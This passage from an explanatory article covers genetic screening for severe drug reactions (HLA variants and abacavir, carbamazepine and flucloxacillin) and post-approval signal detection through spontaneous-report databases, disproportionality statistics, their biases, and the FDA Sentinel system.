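A case-control study starts with patients who have had a reaction and compares them with people who have not. In 2004, Chung and colleagues reported that all 44 of their Taiwanese patients with carbamazepine-induced Stevens–Johnson syndrome carried HLA-B∗15:02, compared with 3 of 101 patients who tolerated the drug. The odds ratio is about 2,500 with the 0.5 continuity correction.

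Far fewer cases would have been enough. If 8% of people carry a variant that has nothing to do with a reaction, the chance that seven patients with the reaction all carry it is about 2 in 100 million. That would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. Later studies confirmed the link with similarly small numbers of patients. Galloway and colleagues cite a Thai study in which 32 of 34 patients with SJS/TEN carried the variant, compared with 7 of 40 controls (odds ratio 75).

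Detecting weak effects requires much larger studies. If a variant carried by 8% of people raises the odds of a reaction by a factor of 1.4, researchers need about 1,600 cases and as many controls for 80% power, even when they test only that variant. Nalabothu and colleagues describe a link of this strength between HLA-B∗55:01 and self-reported penicillin allergy, found in records from more than 600,000 people.

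Even a small case-control study of a rare reaction requires many people to have taken the drug first. *Genetic Factors Influencing Drug-Induced Liver Injury* describes a study that linked flucloxacillin liver injury to HLA-B∗57:01 with only 51 cases (odds ratio 81, confidence interval 23 to 285). The injury affects about 8.5 in 100,000 new users, so it takes about 600,000 new users to produce 51 cases.

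### The carbamazepine screening study

*Carbamazepine-induced toxic effects and HLA-B∗1502 screening in Taiwan* (2011) examined whether screening prevents SJS/TEN. Researchers at 23 hospitals recruited 4,877 people who had never taken carbamazepine and tested them for HLA-B∗15:02. They advised the 7.7% who were carriers to avoid the drug and the others to take it, then telephoned participants every week for two months. None of the non-carriers on carbamazepine developed SJS/TEN. At Taiwan's earlier rate of 0.23%, there would have been about ten cases.

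Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but the study had no concurrent control group. If doctors had become more cautious with carbamazepine since the earlier rate was measured, their caution would account for some of the difference. The study also does not rule out a small risk in non-carriers. About 4,120 non-carriers took the drug, so the upper bound on their risk is roughly 1 in 1,400.

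### PREDICT-1

Abacavir has stronger evidence, from a randomised trial. *HLA-B∗5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of PREDICT-1, which GSK funded. The blinded trial enrolled 1,956 HIV patients in 19 countries who had never taken abacavir, and 5.6% of them carried HLA-B∗57:01. The researchers tested one group before treatment and kept carriers off the drug. Everyone in the other group could take it, and the researchers tested their stored blood samples afterwards.

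The reaction to abacavir causes fever, rash, stomach upset and other symptoms that are easy to confuse with an infection or a reaction to another drug. Doctors therefore tested each suspected case with a skin patch containing abacavir, which causes a local skin reaction in patients whose immune system has reacted to the drug.

| | Screened first | Not screened first |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction diagnosed by a doctor | 27 of 803 (3.4%) | 66 of 847 (7.8%) |
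| Reaction confirmed by patch test | 0 of 802 | 23 of 842 (2.7%) |

All 23 patients with a confirmed reaction were carriers. None of the 1,596 non-carriers who took abacavir had a confirmed reaction, which puts the upper bound on their risk of one at about 1 in 530.

Many of the doctors' diagnoses were probably wrong. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had diagnosed abacavir reactions in 2–7% of patients who were not taking the drug. However, a negative patch test does not rule out a reaction, and six carriers in the unscreened group had a diagnosed reaction but a negative test.

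In trials without screening, doctors had reported abacavir reactions in 3–6% of adults, according to *HLA-B∗57:01 allele prevalence in HIV-infected North American subjects*, so even 300 patients on the drug would have had 9 to 18 cases. These reactions were common enough for ordinary trials to find before genetic research made them preventable. SJS/TEN from carbamazepine is uncommon in Han Chinese patients and rare or very rare in Europeans. Flucloxacillin liver injury is very rare everywhere, and a group of 3,000 patients taking the drug would have only a 23% chance of including a case. The injury can also begin one to four weeks after treatment ends, according to *Genetic and Genomic Approaches to the Study of Drug‐Induced Liver Injury*, so a trial with short follow-up could miss it. Because it usually impairs bile flow, many cases would not meet the criteria for Hy's law.

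### How many people to test

The positive predictive value of a genetic test is the share of carriers who would have the reaction if they took the drug. In PREDICT-1, 23 of the 48 carriers with usable results had a confirmed reaction, so the value was 48%.

For flucloxacillin, the value has to be calculated indirectly. About 85% of patients with the liver injury carry HLA-B∗57:01, according to *Human Leukocyte Antigen (HLA) Signatures and Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury*. Carriers therefore account for about 7.2 of the 8.5 cases per 100,000 users. If 6% of users are carriers, roughly as in PREDICT-1, their risk is 7.2 in 6,000, or 0.12%. *HLA Association with Drug-Induced Adverse Reactions* gives the same figure.

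The number of people to test in order to prevent one case is

1 / (share of carriers × positive predictive value)

This assumes that every carrier avoids the drug and that the replacement is safe. The carbamazepine row also assumes that only carriers are at risk.

| Drug | Users who react | Carriers | Carriers who react | Tests per case prevented | Carriers who avoid the drug per case prevented |
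|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacavir (PREDICT-1, confirmed reactions) | 2.7% | 5.6% | 48% | 37 | 2 |
| Carbamazepine (Taiwan) | 0.23% | 7.7% | 3% | 435 | 33 |
| Flucloxacillin (UK) | 0.0085% | 6% | 0.12% | 14,000 | 830 |

HLA-B∗57:01 has almost the same odds ratio for flucloxacillin injury as HLA-B∗15:02 has for SJS/TEN in the Thai study, but screening for it would be far less useful because the injury is much rarer. Screening only older people would help somewhat. About 45 in 100,000 flucloxacillin users over 70 develop the injury, so if the variant is as strongly linked to the injury at that age, preventing one case would take about 2,600 tests.

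Published figures vary with what researchers count as a case. *Parsing interindividual drug variability* gives about 25 abacavir tests to prevent one case, close to what PREDICT-1's doctor-diagnosed reactions imply. Nalabothu and colleagues list 13, which would be right only if screening prevented nearly all diagnosed reactions, including those not confirmed in PREDICT-1.

### Why most carriers never react

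Nalabothu and colleagues explain that, besides recognising the drug, a T cell that has never encountered its target needs a second signal from the cell that displays the drug, and that chemical messengers in the tissue influence what the T cell does next. Without the second signal, the T cell usually shuts down or dies. Some patients may react because an old viral infection left them with memory T cells that happen to recognise the drug too and are easier to activate. Other genes also affect the risk. For example, variants in the enzymes that trim protein fragments alter the risk from abacavir among carriers of HLA-B∗57:01.

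A test for one HLA variant does not measure any of this. Nalabothu and colleagues reported a positive predictive value below 10% for every drug in their review except abacavir and the antibiotic vancomycin.

### When a test moves to another population

A variant can predict a reaction well in one population and poorly in another, even though the biology is the same. *A marker for Stevens-Johnson syndrome* (2006) found HLA-B∗15:02 in only 4 of 12 European patients with SJS/TEN from carbamazepine, and those four had Asian ancestry. Testing for the variant would have missed every case among the patients without Asian ancestry.

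Allopurinol, a gout drug, can cause SJS/TEN and DRESS, a delayed reaction with rash, fever and organ damage. Researchers in Taiwan linked these reactions to HLA-B∗58:01 in 2005. *HLA-B∗58:01 Misses US Allopurinol SCAR Risk, With Elizabeth Phillips, MD* (Phillips, 2026) discusses a 2025 study by Campbell, Phillips and others of 16 US patients, most of them Black. HLA-B∗58:01 was still a strong risk factor, with an odds ratio of 28 (8.6 to 101), but more than a third of the patients did not carry it. A second variant, HLA-A∗34:02, had an odds ratio of 21 (3.3 to 131). Together, the two variants accounted for over 80% of cases. Percentages from 16 patients are imprecise, but they show that a negative test for HLA-B∗58:01 does not make allopurinol safe for US patients.

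Only one of 63 US patients with a severe skin reaction to the antibiotic co-trimoxazole carried HLA-B∗13:01, a main risk variant in Southeast Asia. Nalabothu and colleagues report that the US patients often had other HLA variants whose binding grooves hold similar protein fragments. Groups of such variants covered 94% of US SJS/TEN cases. Testing for these groups could therefore work in more populations, but would also flag more people who would never react.

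Misdiagnosis can make a genetic test seem less sensitive than it is. One early study suggested that testing for HLA-B∗57:01 detected only 8–16% of abacavir reactions in Black patients, according to *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies*. The variant is much rarer in Black patients, so a larger share of their diagnosed reactions are misdiagnoses, which no genetic test could predict. When researchers later counted only reactions confirmed by patch test, all the affected Black patients carried the variant.

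### Screening in practice

Testing for HLA-B∗57:01 is now standard before patients start abacavir, and confirmed reactions have become rare. This was possible because one variant accounts for essentially all the risk in every population studied, preventing each case takes few tests, and patients have good alternatives.

Carbamazepine screening has been harder to put into practice. Taiwan's national insurance has paid for the test since 2010, but *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry Reminders on HLA-B∗15:02 Screening Rates* (2025) found that one Taiwanese hospital tested only 23.7% of eligible patients before it added reminders to its prescribing software, and 55.6% afterwards. Carbamazepine fell from fourth to tenth place among the drugs that led to injury compensation claims in Taiwan, partly because doctors switched to other medicines. Some of these carry a related risk, such as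 phenytoin, another epilepsy drug whose severe skin reactions are also associated with HLA-B∗15:02.

The variant HLA-A∗31:01 raises the risk of several kinds of skin reaction to carbamazepine. Researchers in Japan tested 1,130 patients for it and gave the 198 carriers other drugs. The odds of a skin reaction were 40% lower than in one set of historical records and 61% lower than in another. The size of the benefit is therefore hard to estimate without a randomised control group.

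Galloway and colleagues now recommend testing all new UK users of carbamazepine for the relevant variants, whatever their ancestry, partly because patients may not know or disclose it. They cite an estimate that 125 northern Europeans would need to be tested for HLA-A∗31:01 to prevent one skin reaction of any kind, and 3,667 to prevent a severe one.

### Findings and label changes in 2026

In September 2026, researchers led by Vanderbilt reported that the variant HLA-A∗32:01 was linked to DRESS from lamotrigine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Psychiatric News' *Gene variation associated with rare life threatening reaction to lamotrigine* reports that 41% of 29 patients with the reaction had the variant, compared with 4% of 290 who had tolerated the drug for at least 90 days, an odds ratio of 16. The two variants on the test panels that US doctors already order showed no association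 with the reaction, according to VUMC News.

LabMedica's *Study identifies genetic marker missing from common pharmacogenomic panels* reports the researchers' estimate that preventing one case would take about 2,400 tests. If 4% of users are carriers, about 96 carriers would have to avoid lamotrigine for each case prevented, and testing would not prevent the 59% of cases that occur in non-carriers. The variant may be more useful after a reaction, in helping doctors work out which of several drugs caused it.

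Some of these variants affect how the body breaks down a drug rather than how the immune system reacts to it. In February 2026, the FDA strengthened its warnings for the cancer drugs capecitabine and fluorouracil, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Updates Safety Labels for Capecitabine, 5-FU* (2026). Patients deficient in the enzyme DPD break these drugs down too slowly and can die from an ordinary dose. Because the harm depends on how much of the drug builds up, some of these patients can take a lower dose, whereas HLA carriers usually need a different drug.

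## Finding signals in voluntary reports after approval

Studies of genetic variants start from patients whose doctors have already connected a reaction to a drug. Regulators first learn of most newly discovered harms through spontaneous reports from clinicians, patients or companies. They collect millions of these reports and search them for drugs and events that appear together unusually often.

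### From suspicion to expert review

If a patient taking the antidepressant venlafaxine develops rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys, the doctor can report it without proof that the drug caused it. EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026) encourages people to report even if the cause is unclear or the package leaflet already lists the reaction.

The doctor can report to the national regulator or to the manufacturer, which has to pass the report on. Coders convert the description into MedDRA terms, and software looks for duplicates, since the doctor, the patient and the company may all report the same case. Other software then counts how often each drug and event appear together and flags pairs that exceed a threshold.

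After a flag, experts check whether the product information already lists the reaction and review the individual reports. A case is more convincing if the event began soon after the first dose, ended when the patient stopped the drug, returned when the patient took the drug again, and has no other likely cause.

Few flags get through this process. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), its staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals from screening and other sources, such as medical journals, in 2025. EMA validated 33 signals that year, and national regulators validated another 27. All 60 went to the EU's drug safety committee, and about 85% drew on data from EudraVigilance, the EU's reporting database. By the end of the year, 26 had led to changes in product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring and 21 were still under assessment. The remaining one, about hospital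 admissions among older people after a live chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine.

### The main databases

The World Health Organization (WHO) began collecting reports from member countries in 1968. Its database, VigiBase, receives reports from more than 160 countries, and about 80% of the reports concern medicines and 20% vaccines (*VigiBase*, 2026). The table shows the size of the three main databases at the end of 2025. The figures for VigiBase and the FDA's system, FAERS, come from *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026).

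| Database | Run by | Reports | After combining or removing repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the WHO | 42.4 million | 39.5 million |
| EudraVigilance | EMA | 31.3 million | 17.9 million cases |
| FAERS | FDA | 26.3 million | 20.3 million |

About 11.1 million reports, more than half of those in FAERS, are also in VigiBase. Finding the same pattern in both databases is therefore not independent confirmation.

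Reporting databases also differ in who sends the reports. Consumers wrote 53% of the FAERS reports that name a type of reporter, and physicians wrote 25%. In Japan's database, physicians wrote 71%. Consumers may notice effects that doctors overlook, but they are less likely to have the test results needed to rule out other causes.

On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), which replaces FAERS and the agency's separate systems for other products. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases. AEMS publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly, although researchers can still download the raw quarterly files for drugs.

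Companies' duty to submit reports has not changed. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a note from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that easier searching and automatic charts may lead more people to misread the data. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says it is unclear how the FDA will check the credibility of reports that it publishes immediately.

### Why reports cannot give an incidence

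Voluntary reports cover only users who had an adverse event, so the database lacks the total number of users needed to calculate a rate. Sales figures can provide a rough estimate of that total, but they do not show what share of cases people report.

The share of adverse reactions that get reported is often small. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for adverse reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median unreported share was 85%. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study, estimated the total number of drug-induced kidney injuries from the overlap between incomplete lists of cases and found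 only 6.1% of them in the national reporting database.

Health professionals' knowledge and attitudes strongly affect whether they report, according to a 2009 review that García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) have since updated.

The share of reactions reported varies too widely for analysts to correct for underreporting by assuming a constant 6%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis reached the national programme. At one Australian hospital, 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Suppose a regulator has 30 reports of such reactions to a drug with 2 million users. Those reports would represent 750 cases, or 1 in 2,700 users, at the Canadian rate, but about 42 cases, or 1 in 48,000 users, at the Australian rate.

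### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis compares a drug's reports with the rest of the database, so it does not require a count of the drug's users. The table below shows an invented database of 1 million reports. The drug appears in 10,000 of them and the event in 2,000.

| | Reports with the event | Reports without the event |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with the drug | a = 60 | b = 9,940 |
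| Reports without the drug | c = 1,940 | d = 988,060 |

If the drug and the event were unrelated, the number of reports expected to mention both would be

E = (a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

Here E is 10,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 20, so the pair appears three times as often as expected. Analysts measure this excess in four main ways. The table shows common thresholds from *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*.

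| Measure | Formula | Value here | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (a × d) / (b × c) | 3.07 | Lower 95% limit above 1, at least 3 reports |
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] | 3.06 | PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, at least 3 reports |
| Information Component (IC) | log₂[(a + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] | 1.56 | Lower 95% limit above 0 |
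| Empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) | See below | A little under 3 | Lower limit of the 90% interval (EB05) at least 2 |

The logarithm of the ROR has a standard error of √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), which gives the ROR a 95% interval of 2.4 to 4.0 in this example. The IC is on a doubling scale, so 0 means the pair appears as often as expected, 1 means twice as often and 2 means four times as often.

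Some kinds of under-reporting do not change the ROR. If doctors report only a tenth of all events with a particular drug, a and b both fall by a factor of ten. If they report only a tenth of the cases of a particular event, whatever the drug, a and c both fall by a factor of ten. The method fails when doctors are more likely to report this event with this drug than with others.

None of these measures is a relative risk. Suppose two drugs have the same number of users and cause liver failure equally often, and each has 20 reports of it. One drug has 1,000 reports in total, and the other has 10,000 because it also causes rashes. Liver failure makes up 2% of the first drug's reports and 0.2% of the second's, so the first drug's PRR is ten times as high. Ranking drugs by their PRRs would make the first drug look far more dangerous to the liver.

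### Shrinkage

Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. With millions of pairs in a database, many will have a single report where almost none was expected. Shrinkage pulls such results towards "no association", and the pull weakens as reports accumulate. In the IC, adding 0.5 to both counts does this. The observed count is 100 times the expected count in every row of this table:

| Observed | Expected | Ratio after shrinkage | IC | Lower 95% limit of the IC |
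|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.9 | 1.6 | −2.2 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 6.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 17.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 67 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

The lower limits use a standard approximation:

IC − 3.3/√(a + 0.5) − 2/(a + 0.5)^1.5

With this formula, one or two reports can never produce a lower limit above zero, however small the expected count.

The EBGM instead estimates the amount of shrinkage from the database. It assumes that each pair has a true reporting ratio λ, and that the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean λE. Across all pairs, λ follows a mixture of two gamma distributions, with parameters α₁, β₁ and α₂, β₂, which the software fits to the whole database. For each pair, the software then calculates Q, the probability that λ came from the first distribution given the pair's own counts. The EBGM is the geometric mean of λ after taking these counts into account:

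EBGM = exp{Q × [ψ(α₁ + a) − ln(β₁ + E)] + (1 − Q) × [ψ(α₂ + a) − ln(β₂ + E)]}

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. When a and E are large, they outweigh the fitted parameters, so the EBGM is close to a/E. The IC corresponds to a simpler model with a single gamma distribution whose parameters are both 0.5.

### Venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis

VigiBase contained 274 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine at the end of 2024, compared with 71 expected, according to Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*. The IC is therefore

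log₂(274.5 / 71.5) = log₂ 3.84 = 1.94

The lower limit is 1.94 − 3.3/√274.5 − 2/274.5^1.5, or 1.74, and the matching formula for the upper limit gives 2.09. This agrees with the published IC of 1.9 (1.7 to 2.1). The pair appears almost four times as often as expected, far too often to be chance. But the interval accounts only for random variation, so it does not show whether venlafaxine causes the injury or something else links the two.

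### How well and how early screening works

Researchers test screening methods on reference sets, which are lists of drug and event pairs where it is already known whether the drug causes the event. Sensitivity is the share of true reactions that a method flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are true reactions. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes a 2015 comparison of methods by Candore and colleagues in databases from regulators, international organisations and drug companies. No method was consistently best. Higher sensitivity often came with lower precision, and results depended heavily on the database and the threshold for flagging a pair. Precision also fell as drugs spent longer on the market.

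Low precision creates a large workload. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 1.6 million drug-event pairs in FAERS, 21% of the total, with at least five reports and a lower 95% limit of the PRR above 1. If chance alone pushed 2.5% of pairs over the threshold, that would account for only about 190,000. Most of the 1.6 million therefore reflect real patterns in what people report, but these patterns often have causes other than a harmful drug.

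EMA narrows the list before its staff begin a detailed review, but the 33 signals it validated in 2025 still equal only 2.7% of the 1,201 it reviewed. Some of the others may have been real reactions that were already known. In an EU pilot, companies also monitored EudraVigilance for selected drugs. Between February 2018 and December 2025, they sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed only one. The EU has since ended the pilot.

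How early a signal appears depends on the number of users and the share of cases reported. The fatal reaction in the opening example affects 1 in 10,000 users. If people report 6% of cases, the third report arrives, on average, after about 500,000 people have taken the drug. If they report 15%, it arrives after about 200,000. Three reports put the IC's lower limit above zero if the expected count is below about 0.3, as it might be for a rare event and a new drug.

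Screening is much worse at finding small increases in common events. The drug in the earlier heart attack example adds 2,000 cases a year to the usual 10,000. If doctors reported 1 in 200 of these 12,000 cases, there would be 60 reports, compared with about 50 if the drug had no effect. The IC would be 0.26, with a lower limit of −0.17. Ten times as many reports would make the excess statistically significant, but biases alone can easily produce a ratio of 1.2.

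### Confounding

Fusaroli and colleagues used VigiBase to show how such biases arise. The table gives observed and expected report counts for four pairs, first in the whole database and then in a more suitable comparison.

| Source of confounding | Drug and event | Whole database | Better comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Polio vaccine, growth retardation | 36 against 11 | 34 against 31 (age 28 days to 2 years) |
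| Indication | Insulin, ischaemic stroke | 167 against 114 | 81 against 166 (reports listing diabetes) |
| Other drugs | Hydrochlorothiazide, cough | 512 against 455 | 322 against 331 (no ACE inhibitor) |
| Sex | Finasteride, breast cancer | 59 against 47 | 47 against 1 (men) |

Polio vaccine seems linked to growth retardation in voluntary reports because doctors vaccinate children at the age when growth problems appear. Comparing reports within age groups removes this apparent link, but only reports that state an age can be compared this way. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure* found that age was missing from 42% of the FAERS reports it used. Restricting the analysis to complete reports left 54% of the reports and 21 of the 31 original signals.

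Insulin users have diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Analysts can correct for this by comparing insulin with other drugs in reports that list diabetes as the reason for treatment. But many reports do not give a usable reason. In FAERS, 28% of the reports with an entry for the reason list it as unknown. A slight excess of strokes with insulin persisted in VigiBase reports that did not mention diabetes, probably because many of those patients had it too.

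Doctors often prescribe hydrochlorothiazide, a blood pressure drug, together with ACE inhibitors, which are known to cause coughs. Excluding reports that mention an ACE inhibitor removes the association between hydrochlorothiazide and coughs, but it also discards 190 of the 512 reports. If a reaction occurred only when patients took two drugs together, excluding reports that mention one of them would hide it.

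Confounding can also conceal an association, as it did with finasteride and breast cancer. Most finasteride users are men, who rarely develop breast cancer, while the rest of the database contains many women. Among men alone, there were 47 reports of breast cancer with finasteride where only one was expected. This does not prove that finasteride causes breast cancer, since studies of patient registries have given conflicting results.

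Analyzing reports by subgroup can also reveal a reaction that affects only some users. The antibiotic ceftriaxone had fewer hepatitis reports than expected overall (297 against 350), but more than expected among people aged 75 to 86 (58 against 34) and those over 85 (31 against 13). The product information now lists hepatitis.

Each additional subgroup adds another chance of a false alarm and contains fewer reports than the whole database. *Exploring the complexities* argues that spontaneous reports are too incomplete for such detailed comparisons, and that differences between men and women can easily come from who seeks care and who reports. Fusaroli and colleagues favour choosing subgroups from prior knowledge and using stricter limits, such as 99% intervals, when testing many. The finasteride and ceftriaxone results support using subgroups for detection, since a search of the whole database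 would have missed both signals. The objection in *Exploring the complexities* is stronger when researchers present a subgroup result as evidence of who is at risk.

### Notoriety

Publicity can create an association by making people more likely to report a particular event with a particular drug. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, compared with 0.03 expected, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 1999 there were 42, compared with 0.4 expected. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed a link, and the media had spread the claim. Reports of autism with other vaccines also rose, although neither MMR nor the other vaccines cause autism.

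Analysts can plot the association over time to see whether it appeared before or after a news story, lawsuit or official warning. But if they use only the reports from before that event, they lose most of the data. A sudden rise can also be the first sign of a real problem, such as a contaminated batch, so its timing alone is not enough reason to dismiss it.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. VigiBase had 886 reports of anhedonia (an inability to feel pleasure) with the cancer drug docetaxel, compared with 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain. That combination appeared in only six other reports in the database, so the reports probably came from one court case. Without the cluster, there were 67 reports, fewer than the 97 expected. Removing a cluster takes careful inspection and can discard truthful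 reports from patients the drug harmed.

### Masking

A drug with a well-known reaction can hide the same reaction in other drugs. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it in VigiBase. Those reports raise the expected count of rhabdomyolysis for every other drug, which makes an excess harder to detect.

The FDA approved venlafaxine in 1993. By 2003, VigiBase had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with the drug, fewer than the 23 expected. After Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, 14 remained and only 6 were expected, which gave an information component (IC) of 1.2 with a lower limit of about 0.3. The association would therefore have been visible in 2003. With the statin reports included, it did not appear until 2010. Removing them from the 2024 data raises the IC from 1.9 to 2.8.

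This remedy requires analysts to know which drug causes the masking. It is harder to apply when many drugs or events each contribute a little. It also removed 19 venlafaxine reports from the 2024 data because those patients had taken statins too.

### Misclassification

Some reports mistakenly list the patient's reason for taking a drug as an adverse event. Lanadelumab prevents attacks of hereditary angioedema, an inherited condition that causes swelling. VigiBase had 1,707 reports of the condition with lanadelumab, compared with 0.6 expected. A reader with medical knowledge would recognise the error, because a drug cannot cause an inherited disease, but a statistical program would rank the pair among the strongest associations in the database. Discarding all such reports could hide real harm, because some drugs worsen the disease they treat.

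The choice of event term can also hide a reaction, as it can in trial tables. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, weakens the immune system. Under the single term "respiratory tract infection" it had 3 reports, compared with 2 expected. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis gave 109 reports, compared with 83 expected. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, narrower terms worked better. It had 1 report of "neuropathy peripheral", compared with 9 expected, but 10 of demyelinating polyneuropathy, a specific kind of nerve damage, compared with 2 expected. Analysts can try several groupings, but this produces more false alarms.

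### Collider bias

Adjusting for differences in reporting can create a bias. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, is an established cause of heart damage, and VigiBase had 359 reports of heart failure with it, compared with 152 expected. An analyst might restrict the search to serious reports, hoping to make different reporting habits more comparable. That would leave 261 reports, compared with 291 expected, and the analyst would miss a real reaction.

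Heart failure makes a report likely to count as serious, whatever the drug. Cancer patients are frail, so their reports often count as serious even when the event is usually minor. Restricting the analysis to serious reports therefore removes many minor events reported with other drugs but fewer of those reported with pembrolizumab. Heart failure then makes up a much larger share of the comparison reports, which nearly doubles the expected count. Statisticians call seriousness a collider because both the drug and the event influence it.

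Analysts can avoid this problem by not restricting reports based on anything that both the drug and the event affect, but they then have to accept some differences in reporting habits that the restriction would have removed.

Restricting the analysis by indication may also strengthen masking. Tisagenlecleucel had 70 reports of anaemia in the whole database, compared with 23 expected. Leukaemia causes anaemia, so an analyst might look only at reports from leukaemia patients. In that group, there were 33 reports of anaemia with tisagenlecleucel, compared with 36 expected. But a third of the comparison reports in the group involved ibrutinib, imatinib or venetoclax, which are also associated with anaemia. The restricted analysis therefore cannot show whether the original association was false.

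### The flood of published analyses

Anyone can download FAERS data and calculate an ROR in minutes. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The REporting of A Disproportionality Analysis for DrUg Safety Signal Detection*, found that the number of published disproportionality analyses rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021. Almost 75% of published studies contained "spin", such as overstating the findings or claiming that a drug caused an event when known biases could explain the association.

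Methods are often unclear as well. *Exploring the complexities* cites a review of 100 studies in which 78% lacked clear definitions of cases, reactions or comparison groups, and 32% did not state the threshold for a signal.

*Adverse drug events associated with tiotropium* includes chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the disease tiotropium treats, in its table of adverse events, with 1,909 reports and an ROR of 18.3. A reader who did not know what the drug was for might mistake COPD for a dangerous side effect.

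False signals can persist for years. An early analysis linked statins to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, but an FDA investigation and later studies found no increase in risk. Another analysis linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury. The signal disappeared when researchers compared reports for these drugs with reports for an alternative treatment instead of the whole database, and later studies suggested that the drugs may protect the kidneys.

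### The READUS-PV guideline

In 2024, an international group published READUS-PV, a guideline for reporting disproportionality analyses. It has 14 items for the main text and four for the abstract. Titles should contain the words "disproportionality analysis" and name the database, the drug and the event. They should avoid vague terms such as "real-world" and misleading ones such as "increased risk". The subtitle of the tiotropium study, for example, includes the phrase "a real-world pharmacovigilance study".

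Under the guideline, researchers should also explain why spontaneous reports can answer their question and what the analysis adds to earlier ones. They should describe the database and say when they extracted the data, how they cleaned it and whether they examined individual cases.

In *Exploring the complexities*, staff of the drug company Takeda welcome the guideline but doubt that it will solve the problem. Nobody has shown that it reduces false alarms, and an analysis can follow every item and still be confounded. The Takeda staff propose that regulators lead a consortium with universities and industry to set standards for validating and sharing signals. This could prevent unjustified alarm, but drug companies have an interest in fewer published warnings about their products, and restrictions on publication could also delay a true warning.

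### What the method is meant to do

Defenders of disproportionality analysis reply that these failures come from expecting too much of it. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* describes it as a first-pass screen that directs experts to the reports most worth reading. It cannot estimate risk or establish cause on its own, and it rarely supports a regulatory decision without other evidence. But its speed makes it irreplaceable for detecting reactions that are rare, unpredictable and usually caused by drugs.

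Regulators' practice supports this defence, since they review the cases before acting. That review can provide evidence that a count of reports cannot, as it did for the asthma drug montelukast. VigiBase has 31 reports of abnormal sensitivity to light with montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected, and Fusaroli and colleagues found no excess in any subgroup they examined. Yet the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports. They came from eight countries, and in 15 of them montelukast was the only suspected drug. In four patients the reaction cleared up after they stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when they took it again.

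Many outside researchers publish a screening result without the case review that is supposed to follow it. The review requires the written account of each case, which regulators keep out of the public files to protect patients' privacy. Researchers may have to request these accounts under freedom of information laws. Even a convincing series of cases does not show how often a reaction occurs. Estimating that requires health records that also include people who took the drug and were not harmed.

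## Searching insurance and hospital records with the FDA's Sentinel system

Researchers can use insurance and hospital records to calculate how often an event occurs among a drug's users and compare that rate with the rate in similar people who took a different drug. A planned search of such records is a form of active surveillance. A 2007 US law required the FDA to set up a system for this with data on at least 100 million people, so the agency built the Sentinel System. Its core is the Active Risk Identification and Analysis system (ARIA), which combines records, mostly insurance claims, with standard analysis programs.

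### How Sentinel works

An insurance claim shows which drug a pharmacy dispensed, or which diagnosis and procedure a doctor or hospital billed for. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how the FDA searches these claims. Insurers and other data partners convert their records to a common format and keep them on their own computers. Before any study, they run software that checks more than 900 features of their data for errors. For a study, the operations centre sends every partner the same program to run. The partners return summary results, which the centre combines for the FDA.

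In April 2024, the Sentinel database had 371 million patient identifiers and 1.3 billion person-years of data. About 128.7 million people were still enrolled and adding data. The identifiers outnumber the US population, presumably because people who change insurers can be counted again. The average identifier covers only about 3.5 years, which is too short to detect harms such as cancer that can take a decade to appear.

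### How many users a study needs

Suppose a new drug doubles the yearly risk of an event from 1 to 2 in 10,000. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, detecting this increase with 80% power requires about 235,000 users of the new drug and the same number of users of a comparison drug. With four comparison patients for each user of the new drug, about 177,000 users of the new drug are enough.

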